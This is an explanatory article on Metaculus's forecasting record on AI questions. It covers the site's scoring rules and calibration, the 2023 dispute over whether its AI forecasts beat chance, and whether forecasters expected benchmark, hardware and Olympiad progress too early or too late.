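# Metaculus's track record on AI questions and its published calibration

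## How Metaculus combines, scores and publishes its forecasts

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it in 2015. It resembles a prediction market, but users state probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines these into a single public forecast. Its questions cover elections, epidemics, wars and technology, and one of the most cited is about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. That question is still open, so the evidence for trusting the site on AI has to come from questions whose outcomes are already known. Metaculus scores its forecasts on those questions and plots the results on a public track record page. Its AI forecasts have done worse than its forecasts in general. How much worse depends on which score is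 used and at what point in a question's life it is applied.

### From question to resolution

Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators pick and edit the ones that go live. A binary question resolves Yes or No, and forecasters give a probability. A continuous question asks for a number or a date, and forecasters give a probability distribution. Each question has written resolution criteria that determine its outcome. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract. It avoids changing them once forecasting has opened, and its administrators follow their text, not the accompanying background material. Forecasters may revise their forecasts until the close date. The listed resolution date is often only a guess.

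Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, as they did when nobody could establish whether at least 100 Russian troops had entered Kyiv in 2022. Since April 2023 they have also been able to annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording is inadequate. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, which did not clearly define ignition. Neither kind of question is scored, so the track record excludes both.

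### The two aggregates

The Community Prediction, the site's main aggregate, is a weighted median of users' forecasts. Metaculus takes each forecaster's latest number, ranks these from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. It uses an unweighted example to show why it prefers a median. Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar then joins at 20%, and the median drops to 60%, whereas a plain average would have dropped to 53%. When Bailey later withdraws, the median becomes 50%.

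To keep stale forecasts from skewing the Community Prediction, Metaculus by default withdraws any forecast that hasn't been updated for a tenth of the question's lifetime. It also excludes bots' forecasts from the Community Prediction unless otherwise noted on the question's page. It hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones.

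For years Metaculus also ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. According to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, this proprietary algorithm weighted forecasters by their past performance and then extremised the result, pushing the probability towards 0 or 1. In 2018, Metaculus's *Track record improvements* reported that the algorithm's Brier score (an error measure, defined below) had been 33% lower than the community's over the previous six months. But on questions that resolved in 2021, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.107 for the algorithm and 0.108 for the community. Metaculus deprecated the algorithm in November 2024, and users can now see its output only in a separate tool, the Aggregation Explorer.

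Older discussions also cite a "postdiction", which is what the current algorithm would have forecast given calibration data from all other questions, including ones that resolved later. Because a postdiction uses hindsight, its score is weak evidence of how well anyone forecast at the time.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over N forecasts:

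Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of Yes, and oᵢ is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 100% averages 0.33.

Metaculus grades its users with a different rule, the log score:

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

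A higher log score is better, and the maximum is 0. The log and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 99.9% gets 0.998, which is only slightly worse. Their log scores differ more, at −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus chose the log score for this sensitivity because it wants to forecast rare and consequential events well.

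Since negative numbers confused people, the site rescales the log score into a Baseline score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines for binary questions as

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂(probability given to what happened) + 1)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores +100. The site accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so actual scores range from −897 to +99.9. Over all resolved questions up to November 2023, the average binary score was +13.

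The Brier score and the log score are both "proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect a Baseline score of +28 from forecasting 80%, +21 from 90% and −34 from 99%.

### Scoring a number or a date

On a continuous question any exact answer has probability zero, so the site uses the height of the forecast curve, the probability density, at the true answer:

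continuous Baseline score = 100 × (ln(density at the outcome) − ln(baseline)) / 2

Metaculus scales density so that a flat forecast over the whole range has a density of 1. The baseline is 1 if the answer must fall inside the range, 0.95 if it can fall outside at one end, and 0.9 if it can fall outside at either end. With a closed range, a forecast with a density of 4 at the correct answer scores about +69.

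This rule gives no credit for a near miss. Take a question with a range of 2025 to 2045, about an event that comes in 2031. One forecaster had packed nearly everything into 2030, another into 2040. Both had the minimum density on 2031, and both get the worst possible score, about −230. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does separate them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is x or less, y is the true answer, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Each x defines a yes-or-no question ("is the answer x or less?"), and the integral adds up the Brier-style penalties over all of them, so lower scores are better. The two forecasters above would score roughly one year and nine years. Metaculus considered scores that use the whole distribution, surveyed its users, found them fairly evenly split and kept the density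 rule. Analysts of its AI record have used both kinds of score, which can rank the same forecasts differently.

### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a weaker standard than accuracy, as three made-up forecasters show.

| Forecast | Outcomes of ten questions | Brier score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
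| 80% on each | 8 Yes, 2 No | 0.16 | +28 |
| 50% on each | 5 Yes, 5 No | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99% on each | 8 Yes, 2 No | 0.20 | −34 |

The forecaster who said 80% is perfectly calibrated, with eight penalties of 0.04 and two of 0.64 that average 0.16. The one who said 50% is also perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts are useless because they don't indicate which five events would happen. The overconfident forecaster in the last row does better than chance by the Brier score but worse by the Baseline score, so a claim that somebody did "better than chance" needs to name the scoring rule.

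There is a catch in the first row as well. Anyone who knew only the base rate, the share of the questions that resolve Yes, could have said 80% throughout and scored the same 0.16. A standard identity makes this visible. Group the forecasts by the probability stated; then

Brier score = calibration error − separation + b(1 − b)

where b is the base rate, calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of Yes results in its group, and separation is the average squared gap between each group's share and b. For the 80% forecaster the terms are 0, 0 and 0.16. For the 50% forecaster they are 0, 0 and 0.25. The whole difference comes from one set of questions being more lopsided than the other.

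A skilled forecaster might give 80% to ten questions, eight of which resolve Yes, and 20% to ten others, two of which resolve Yes, so that half of the twenty resolve Yes. The score is again 0.16, but it now breaks down as 0 − 0.09 + 0.25, where the 0.09 measures how well the forecaster separated the likelier questions from the less likely ones. A forecaster who said 50% on the same twenty would score 0.25.

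A calibration plot shows only the first of the three terms. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability, sorted into bins, and the vertical axis shows the share of forecasts in each bin whose questions resolved Yes. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that events happened less often than forecast, and points above it mean that they happened more often. Random guessing gives a flat line, while the 50% forecaster gives a single point exactly on the diagonal.

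Metaculus's 2016 *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* included an early calibration plot, which covered the first 48 questions to resolve and only the better predictors. Low probabilities were well calibrated, but events given high probabilities happened less often than users predicted. Metaculus suggested that a likely event can fail to happen in many separate ways, which are hard to keep in mind together. The plot is based on only 48 outcomes, however many predictions users made, so one surprise can move a point a long way. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% on ten independent questions will see exactly eight Yes results only about 30% of the time. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* had only 64 binary AI questions, so it put 50% confidence intervals around the points. If the forecasts are calibrated, about half of such intervals should cross the diagonal.

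### When the forecast is taken

The track record page has offered filters by date and category, along with a histogram of scores, since 2018. Visitors soon found that accuracy varied by subject. That year, both aggregates scored worse than 0.24 on cryptocurrency questions, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question. By 2023, visitors could also choose the aggregate, the scoring rule and when the page evaluated each forecast.

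A forecast's score depends a good deal on when it is evaluated. For questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, the page showed a Brier score for the Community Prediction of 0.092 at resolution, the default setting, and 0.126 averaged over each question's life. Suppose a forecast stays at 60% for ninety days, rises to 95% for the last ten as news comes in, and the event happens. It scores 0.0025 at resolution but 0.144 averaged over the hundred days. The score at resolution mostly reflects how well forecasters followed the news, so the average is more relevant to anyone who consults Metaculus about an event some way off.

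An average score over a question's life mixes early forecasts with late ones. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* separates them by plotting the community's Brier score against the time left until resolution. It also plots the score to expect if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, which for a forecast of p is p(1 − p). This is a useful comparison because the expected score rises when forecasters are less certain. The analysis was limited at long horizons in 2023, when Metaculus had only eight resolved questions that could be scored five years before resolution.

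Metaculus also averages each user's score over time. If a question resolves before its scheduled close, every remaining day counts as a score of 0. Metaculus explains the rule with the example of a worker who has a 20% chance of being fired at a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. Honest forecasts of the chance of being fired this year are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without the zeros, these forecasts have an expected score of +36, while claiming 99% this week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68. With the zeros, the expected scores are +56 for the honest forecasts and +48 for the exaggerated ones. The drawback is that someone who rightly expected an early breakthrough gets a small score for it.

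### Accuracy across the whole site

*Less Noise, More Truth*, which Metaculus wrote after a decade of forecasting, calls the Community Prediction well calibrated and points to the track record page, but quotes no Brier score. It reports that the Community Prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024 in the annual forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, which draws thousands of entrants. Metaculus also says that its forecasts beat real-money markets and the polling site FiveThirtyEight in the 2022 US midterms, and experts at the Centers for Disease Control early in the COVID-19 pandemic. These good results are evidence of accuracy relative to other forecasters on particular sets of questions. However, a forecaster can win a contest and still be miscalibrated, and none of these results concerns AI in particular.

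*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* offers a more informative comparison, with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule forecasts (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s Yes results among n earlier questions in the same category, so it soon settles near the base rate. Over all binary questions outside question groups, it scored 0.247, barely better than always forecasting 50%, while the Community Prediction scored 0.127. Both figures average over the questions' lives, so the crowd benefited from late news, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that the crowd adds information across the site as a whole.

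*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a Brier score of 0.084 for the Community Prediction on 568 binary questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters each. The paper focused on three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Because the models might have seen some outcomes in training, Spiro also calculated the scores without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. The human crowd's score rose to 0.100 on the remaining 414, so it must have averaged about 0.04 on the excluded questions, many of which were probably easy for people too. Because the score depends so much on which questions are included, the fall from 0.126 in 2023 to 0.084 is no evidence that Metaculus has improved.

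## The 2023 dispute over whether the AI forecasts beat chance

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* broke the track record down by subject. Averaged over each question's life, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 across the site. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo called the community's AI forecasts "close to random". Metaculus disputed this two months later, using a larger set of questions. The two sides had similar numbers and disagreed mostly about what a forecast has to beat to count as better than chance.

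Only 46 binary questions in the category had resolved, so a single surprise could matter. If the crowd gives an event 80%, the question adds 0.04 to the total when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. Changing that one outcome moves the average over 46 questions by 0.013, the full difference between 0.237 and 0.25. Grilo also pointed out that other categories contained AI questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category.

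### The reply from Metaculus

Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, all Metaculus staff, replied in May 2023 with *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*. They pooled four AI categories, which gave them 64 resolved binary questions with 10,497 forecasts and 88 resolved continuous questions with 13,683 forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 binary questions | CRPS, 88 continuous questions |
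|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 (50% every time) | 0.172 (uniform over the range) |

Metaculus objected that the figure of 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of its AI questions, but that subset had 46 questions and the larger set had 64. If all 46 were in the larger set with unchanged scores, the other 18 must have averaged about 0.13, close to the site-wide figure, and adding them accounts for the improvement from 0.237 to 0.207.

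The larger set is the better sample, though it is more mixed. It covers funding for AI labs, export bans and the popularity of research fields as well as what AI systems can do. Metaculus warned that a good record across these subjects doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

### Calibration is no defence against the charge

The Metaculus team ran a simulation to find out how much luck could have affected the score of 0.207. They assumed that the average Community Prediction for each of the 64 questions was exactly right, so a question averaging 30% had a 30% chance of resolving Yes. In each of many runs, they drew a random outcome for every question, independently of the others, and scored the forecasts against those outcomes. Nearly a quarter of the runs gave a score worse than 0.207.

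A perfectly calibrated crowd could therefore easily have scored as badly as the real one. The calibration plot was consistent with this, since about half of its 50% confidence intervals crossed the diagonal. Metaculus argued that if the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the Community Prediction is near chance.

Passing the calibration test doesn't show that a forecaster beats chance. Someone who says 50% for each of 64 tosses of a fair coin gets a Brier score of 0.25 both in reality and in every run of the simulation, so the test never rejects calibration, even though this forecaster does no better than chance. The argument also gets easier to make with less evidence, because with only five resolved questions it would be hard to reject calibration for almost anyone.

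The crowd's average score of 0.207 was itself better evidence for Metaculus. A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability between about 29% and 71% should expect a score worse than that. To average 0.207, the crowd had to make a fair number of forecasts outside that range and be right about most of them.

Suppose the crowd had forecast either 25% or 75% on every question. A forecast on the right side of 50% then gets a penalty of 0.0625 and one on the wrong side gets 0.5625, so an average near 0.207 over 64 questions means about 18 misses. Someone choosing sides by coin toss would average 32 misses and would get 18 or fewer less than once in a thousand attempts. That is good evidence that the crowd did better than chance. However, six more misses would have raised its score to 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% on every question.

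The same calculation for Grilo's 46 questions gives about 16 misses. Tossing a coin would produce 23 misses on average, and 16 or fewer about 3% of the time. But with 18 misses, the simplified crowd would score worse than a forecaster who always said 50%. So "close to random" was a fair description of how little the forecasts in that category gained over saying 50%, though it doesn't mean the forecasters knew nothing.

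### Tougher baselines than 50%

Saying 50% ignores an easy piece of information, which is that most questions about whether something will happen resolve No. Grilo put the base rate for binary questions in the AI category at 36.5%. Forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored

0.365 × (1 − 0.365) = 0.232

The Community Prediction's score of 0.237 is slightly worse than the base rate's. Grilo also recalculated the crowd's score from forecasts at evenly spaced dates and got 0.230, which is slightly better than the base rate's. Either way, the crowd's separate forecasts scored about the same as one number applied to every question. The Metaculus Prediction, at 0.168, beat the base rate comfortably, but Metaculus has since retired it, and people now quote the Community Prediction.

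Comparing forecasts with the base rate is unfair in one respect, because nobody knows the base rate until the questions have resolved. Laplace's rule of succession uses only earlier results, and the comparison described in the previous section also applied it to AI. Across all the AI categories, the rule scored 0.248 and the Community Prediction 0.210. In the "artificial intelligence" category alone, they scored 0.271 and 0.234. The sets of questions don't match exactly, but the Community Prediction did beat the base rate that a forecaster could have known at the time.

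The crowd beat the rule based on past outcomes by much less on AI questions than across the whole site. Its score (lower is better) was about 15% lower than the rule's on AI questions and about 49% lower across the site. The rule did almost equally badly on both, so past outcomes were no worse a guide to AI questions than to others. The crowd's lead was smaller on AI questions because the forecasters added less to what past outcomes showed.

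### Forecasts made months ahead

Each of these scores is an average over a question's life, so it includes forecasts from the question's last days. When a reader asked about earlier forecasts, Grilo took the following Brier scores from the track record page. The AI columns cover only the "artificial intelligence" category.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, whole site |
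|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

Grilo observed that the community's AI forecasts made more than six months ahead did about as badly as saying 50%, or worse. But the one-year figure of 0.254 is based on 13 questions. Changing the outcome of one event that the crowd had put at 80% would move it by 0.046, to 0.208 or 0.300. The last row covers a single question, on which the crowd gave the actual outcome about 46% and the algorithm gave it about 92%.

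The rows also contain different questions, since only a question that was open for at least a year can have a score from a year before it resolved. That probably explains why the algorithm scored better a year before resolution than at resolution. The long-lived questions must have suited it, by luck or because they were easier. Grilo noted that longer-lived questions across the site tended to resolve Yes less often, which makes a low score easier to get. The table is therefore weak evidence that the crowd's AI forecasts get worse with distance. It also provides no evidence that the crowd did better than a constant forecast of 50% six months or more ahead, the range that matters to most people who use forecasts to plan.

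The crowd's score on AI questions was poor even at the moment of resolution (top row), when all the news was available. It was more than twice the site-wide score.

### Questions about numbers and dates

Metaculus also tested whether luck could explain its result on continuous questions. The team drew 88 questions at random from the original 88, allowing repeats, and averaged the CRPS over the draw. They repeated this many times to see how much the average depended on which questions were drawn. Fewer than one draw in a thousand did as badly as the uniform forecast's 0.172. Metaculus acknowledged that luck could more easily account for the Brier result.

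Metaculus also described the crowd as considerably better on continuous questions than on binary ones. Comparing the crowd's scores of 0.096 and 0.207 directly exaggerates the difference, because CRPS averages over many thresholds, some of which are easy for anyone. A uniform forecast scores 0.172 on continuous questions and 0.25 on binary ones. The crowd's error was 44% lower than the uniform forecast's on continuous questions and 17% lower on binary ones, so a clear gap remains.

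A uniform forecast is easy to beat. For example, a question might ask for the level of a share index in six months, with the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose today's level is 0.40 and the answer turns out to be 0.45. The uniform forecast gets a CRPS of 0.086. Someone who looks up today's level and spreads the forecast evenly between 0.30 and 0.50 gets 0.029, without knowing anything about AI. Metaculus gave no score for this kind of forecast, so its test doesn't show how much of the crowd's advantage came from knowing current values and how much from foresight.

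Metaculus's forecasts look worse on the log score. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) examined questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with prize money for forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Many of them were probably among Metaculus's 88 questions, since Metaculus included a category called "Forecasting AI Progress". The Metaculus Prediction had an average log score of 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform forecast, which scores 0 on this scale, and about 30% did worse. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

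The two verdicts differ partly because the scores penalize overconfidence differently. The CRPS, as Metaculus calculated it, can't get worse than 1. The log score has no such limit, so a few narrow forecasts in the wrong place can ruin an average. Prieto also scored the algorithm at closing time, rather than the Community Prediction over each question's life. Prieto found no sign that the score changed with the time between a question's close and its resolution, which is another reason to be cautious about Grilo's breakdown by time.

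### Why extremising helped on one kind of question and hurt on the other

The Metaculus Prediction scored better than the Community Prediction on binary AI questions (0.182 against 0.207, where lower is better) but worse on continuous ones (0.103 against 0.096). The gap on continuous questions was larger by the log score, at 0.842 against 0.969, where higher is better. In the comments on its analysis, Metaculus explained that the community had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions with the worst scores, and that extremising had made this worse.

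On a binary question, extremising helps if each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, because the median then tends to be too cautious. Prieto found very weak evidence of such caution on 23 binary questions from an earlier AI series. On a continuous question, extremising narrows the distribution. If the distribution was already too narrow and in the wrong place, this leaves even less probability near the true answer. Cutting the density there from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers a natural-log score by 0.69 but may hardly change the CRPS.

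Metaculus didn't separate the effect of extremising from that of weighting forecasters by their records, so the good binary score can't be credited to either one.

### How much the sample can support

Both the simulation and the resampling treat questions as independent, and AI questions often aren't. A jump in the ability of language models can settle several questions about test scores at once, and a crowd that failed to expect it will be wrong on all of them. If the scores of *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

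n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 64 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that comes to about 15. The true correlation is unknown, but six extra misses are much less remote when outcomes come in clusters. The result for continuous questions starts from a wider margin and can survive more of this, though "less than one in a thousand" is surely too strong. Metaculus could have allowed for the problem by resampling related questions as a group.

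Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than many others. If so, comparing the AI score of 0.207 with the site-wide score is unfair to the AI forecasters. In *Calibration City*, wasabipesto, the pseudonymous developer of a site that compares forecasting platforms, had the same worry about comparing platforms' overall Brier scores, and chose to match equivalent questions across platforms instead. A similar test for AI would score other forecasters on the same 64 questions. Until somebody does that, a poor score could reflect hard questions or weak forecasting. The distinction matters less to someone deciding how far to rely on the forecasts, because a forecast that barely improves on 50% is equally unhelpful in both cases.

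In the reply, Metaculus employees were assessing their employer's product. One commenter called this an obvious conflict of interest and asked for the data and code. Metaculus pointed to its public data interface and offered to share the code, which it had not published. Grilo had published both a spreadsheet and code.

The Community Prediction's score doesn't depend on trusting Metaculus's staff. The comparison with Laplace's rule took a score of 0.210 for 64 AI questions from the track record page, and the staff reported almost the same score, 0.207. For the Metaculus Prediction, the comparison gives 0.160 and the staff give 0.182, which is less favorable to their employer. Neither analysis explains the difference. The conflict of interest matters more for the choice of baselines, because Metaculus compared its binary forecasts with 50% and random guessing but left out the base rate, which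 Grilo had already calculated.

Nobody appears to have published an AI-only Brier score or CRPS for the Community Prediction since 2023. Spiro covered questions that resolved up to the end of 2025, but the comparison by subject included only 24 technology questions and gave no Brier score for them. The matched comparison by wasabipesto rates Metaculus best on scientific topics, but has no separate result for AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* is about how well AI systems forecast, which is a different subject. The published AI scores therefore cover only questions that had resolved by mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4's release.

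## Whether Metaculus expected AI progress too soon or too late

The Brier score of 0.207 measures the size of the crowd's errors on AI questions, but not whether the crowd expected progress too soon or too late. The direction of the errors varied by type of question. Up to 2021, the crowd gave too much probability to AI developments happening by a set date. It then expected too little progress on standard tests of AI systems, and too much growth in research papers and computing hardware.

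### Questions that resolved by mid-2021

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research group Rethink Priorities, collected 259 AI questions from Metaculus. Dillon used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, so that the result would not depend on late news.

On the binary questions, Metaculus tended to expect too much AI progress. Forty-one of the resolved questions asked whether a development would occur by a given date, typically two or three months away. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of these developments would occur, but 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions independent, there would be a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer occurring. Dillon cautioned that AI questions probably aren't independent, which makes the shortfall less surprising.

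This bias did not show in the Brier score, which was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if the same forecasts had been perfectly calibrated. An invented example shows how this can happen. Events given a 30% chance happen 20% of the time, and events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time, so every forecast is ten percentage points too high. The low forecasts score 0.17 and the high ones 0.25, where a calibrated forecaster would expect 0.21 on both. With equal numbers of each, the average is also 0.21.

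Some of the crowd's misses had mundane causes. Performance on one task did not improve, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. On another, a system met the technical requirements, but nobody submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. Dillon's earlier work had also found that forecasts on Metaculus's longer-range questions leaned towards Yes, so part of the bias may come from how people answer "will it happen?" questions in general.

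On the 16 numeric questions, Metaculus leaned neither way, with eight outcomes implying faster progress than forecast and eight implying slower. But the crowd was far too confident. Only two of the 16 outcomes fell inside the middle 50% of the forecast, where about eight should have. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, two or fewer would fall there about 1 time in 500.

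A question about when something will happen resolves only once it has happened, so the events that come early resolve first. This can make the crowd look too slow even when its forecasts are perfect. If a hundred events each have a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2021 and a 50% chance by 2030, and the crowd forecasts exactly that, about ten of the questions will have resolved at the end of 2021, all of them years before the median. Seven of Dillon's 41 date questions had resolved, and six of those events came earlier than the crowd's median. The crowd had given five of them less than a 25% chance of happening as early as they did, but the same selection effect applies to these results.

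Dillon therefore looked at the unresolved date questions as well. The crowd had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of having happened by then. Even on the lowest reading of those probabilities, it expected nearly six of the 11 to have happened. Four had, though commenters argued that a fifth should have counted. With these questions included, the crowd no longer appears to have expected progress too late, and the results lean slightly toward it having expected progress too soon.

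A backlog of overdue questions makes these results less certain. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that up to 40 would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later that hadn't happened. Forty more outcomes could easily have changed the results.

### The AI progress tournament

The best test of whether Metaculus expected AI progress too soon or too late comes from Prieto, who also checked the 69 resolved questions of the Open Philanthropy tournament for bias. For each question, Prieto calculated how much of the forecast's probability lay below the true answer. If a forecast gives an 80% chance to scores below the one that AI systems reached, the outcome is at the forecast's 80th percentile, and progress was faster than the median forecast. Prieto reversed the scale on questions where a lower number means faster progress.

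If forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. Prieto compared the actual spread with this even one, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and found no significant difference at the 5% level, so the questions as a whole gave no evidence of bias. But the test pooled different kinds of questions, and their opposite errors cancelled out. The table shows how many outcomes fell in each part of the distribution for each kind of question.

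| Subject | Questions | Slowest quarter of the forecast | Middle half | Fastest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Research papers | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 69 | 24 | 29 | 16 |

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Half of the benchmark outcomes fell in the quarter of the forecast distribution that represented the fastest progress, and no outcome of any other kind did. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in hardware and publications. The economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

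Much of the benchmark error came from forecasters expecting the current record to stand. One question asked for the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of recognising objects in images. When forecasting closed four months earlier, half of the probability lay between 57.3 and 57.6. About a month later a new paper beat the record, and the question resolved at 58.7. A record can't fall, so a narrow forecast around the current record will be either right or too low. On two other tests nobody made progress before the question resolved, and similarly narrow forecasts earned some of the best scores in the tournament.

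These forecasts came from the Metaculus Prediction, a now-retired algorithm that may have made the tendency worse. On one language test, someone beat the record a few days before forecasting closed. The algorithm then predicted, with a very narrow distribution, that the record would stay near the new figure for the next nine months or more, while the Community Prediction stayed more spread out.

The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI. The 17 questions on research papers covered a handful of fields over overlapping periods, so a single slowdown in publishing counted many times. For example, forecasters expected about 4,000 papers on reinforcement learning in the year to January 2022, and 3,375 appeared. The two worst misses on hardware were about graphics performance per dollar. The forecast for January 2022 was about 69 points per dollar and the result was 23, because a chip shortage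 and demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed up prices. Other questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which, as Prieto pointed out, mostly run numerical simulations. One overestimate does bear directly on AI. The largest training run by February 2023 used a little over half as much computation as the median forecast predicted.

Prieto thought there was about an 80% chance that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmark progress, but expected forecasters to have learned somewhat from it. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

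A year earlier, *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) reviewed 22 Metaculus questions on the same four subjects and found decent accuracy and calibration. It averaged only five or six questions per subject, which would make biases in opposite directions hard to detect.

### Whether the tournament scores were as poor as they look

Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected to Prieto's comparison of the tournament's average log score, 0.701, with the site-wide 2.17. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, whereas Metaculus forecasters can usually keep updating until much nearer the event. Mühlbacher would have preferred scores averaged over each question's life, though he expected qualitatively similar results.

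Prieto accepted this as an important caveat, and the dates support it. All 69 questions closed at least 120 days before they resolved, and 32 closed more than a year before. The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 therefore reflects the difficulty of forecasting further ahead as well as any weakness on AI. Prieto found no decline in scores within the tournament as the time between closing and resolution grew, but that time was always at least four months, so the result is weak evidence about questions that close shortly before they resolve.

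The average also depends heavily on a few questions. Without the two on graphics performance per dollar, it would rise from 0.701 to about 0.93. Four high-scoring questions account for half of the total score.

Mühlbacher also objected to the finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform one, because even a perfect forecast can often fail that test. For example, the sum of two dice has 11 possible values, so a uniform forecast gives each about 9%. The correct forecast gives more than that only to sums from 5 to 9, which come up two-thirds of the time, so the uniform forecast scores better on the other third of rolls. The 70% result is therefore compatible with anything from mediocre to excellent forecasting.

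### Two benchmarks that Metaculus forecast well

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a more direct comparison on two benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. In 2021 he had commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, another forecasting platform. Its forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but a model called Minerva scored 50.3% on the last day of that month.

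The second round was the first to include Metaculus. On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt recorded a personal forecast for June 2023, and compared it with the Metaculus crowd's forecast from the same day. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd gave very similar distributions but expected slightly more progress, and Steinhardt judged its forecasts slightly better overall. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was much too low, and the result fell far outside its range.

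The Metaculus forecast was made after Minerva, so it doesn't show that the crowd foresaw the jump from about 7% to 50%. But Hypermind's forecasters had the same news and another month to absorb it, and their median for MMLU was still only 72.5%, below the 74% or so that Steinhardt had calculated would come from simply combining two existing methods. The Metaculus crowd had updated properly, at least on these two questions.

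Even here, the conclusion depended on the resolution criteria. The paper behind the MATH result also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that score didn't count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the same forecasts would have looked too cautious.

### The Olympiad gold medal

Metaculus's *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (question 6728, 2021) is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In October 2024 the median forecast was July 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to October 2028. On 4 July 2025 the median was 21 June 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard, and Google DeepMind followed within days.

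Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the Olympiad certified Google's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. Neither system was open-source, so the Metaculus question stayed open, and these results don't show that its forecast was a year too late. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a wager on similar terms that deliberately left out the open-source condition, so an AI winning in July 2025 satisfied it.

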